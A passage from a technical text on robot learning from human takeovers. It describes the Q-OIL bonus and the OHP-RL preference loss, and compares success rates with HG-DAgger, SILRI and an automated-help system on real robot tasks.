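where $r$ is the task reward, the bonus applies only during a takeover, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. $Q_{\text{task}}$ is a separate estimate of the value of the next state $s'$ and action $a'$, based on the task reward alone. This separation prevents a perverse incentive. If the bonus also raised the value of the steps leading up to a takeover, the policy could learn to get stuck because human help would follow. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus loses its influence.

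Four people then supervised training on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did better than the other methods tested, including HG-DAgger. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on a real two-armed robot. The model put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 percent of 30 attempts. A method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the takeovers, but had no bonus, never succeeded. When the task was pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70 and 30 percent, but each method had only ten attempts.

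A takeover can also serve as a preference, because the system knows which action the robot had planned. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, record the human's action $a_p$ as preferred and the robot's planned action $a_w$ as rejected. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, they train the policy's current action $a$ to reduce

$$\beta(s)\big(\lVert a - a_p\rVert - \lVert a - a_w\rVert\big).$$

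This pulls $a$ towards the human's action and away from the rejected one. The weight $\beta(s)$ depends on the state and is meant to be larger where the human's action still looks better than the policy's. The human's action and the rejected one are the robot counterpart of an edit pair.

The table compares success rates, in percent, on three real tasks performed without human help. SILRI also combines reinforcement learning with takeovers, but it imitates the human's actions.

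| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| SILRI | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| OHP-RL | 100 | 70 | 68 |

HG-DAgger was not given the reward for success, so its low scores do not show that imitation itself makes poor use of takeovers. OHP-RL also depended on the reward. Without reinforcement learning in its policy training, its success rate on the bell task fell to 34 percent.

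OHP-RL, the preference method, coped better with crude corrections than SILRI did. When operators only moved the robot out of danger and not towards the goal, success on the sandbag task fell from 68 to 52 percent with OHP-RL and from 66 to 30 percent with SILRI. As with partly edited drafts, a correction can be useful as a preference even when it is a poor example to imitate.

Automated help can replace most of these takeovers. Lin and colleagues' system learns when to leave the policy in control, when to steer the robot back towards a recorded demonstration and when to run a scripted routine. It regularly withholds help to check how well the policy performs alone. Across five real-world tasks, it had a success rate of 89.7 percent and a human intervention rate of 0.8 percent, compared with 83.7 percent and 54 percent for HIL-SERL. People still supply the demonstrations and can override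 the robot for safety.
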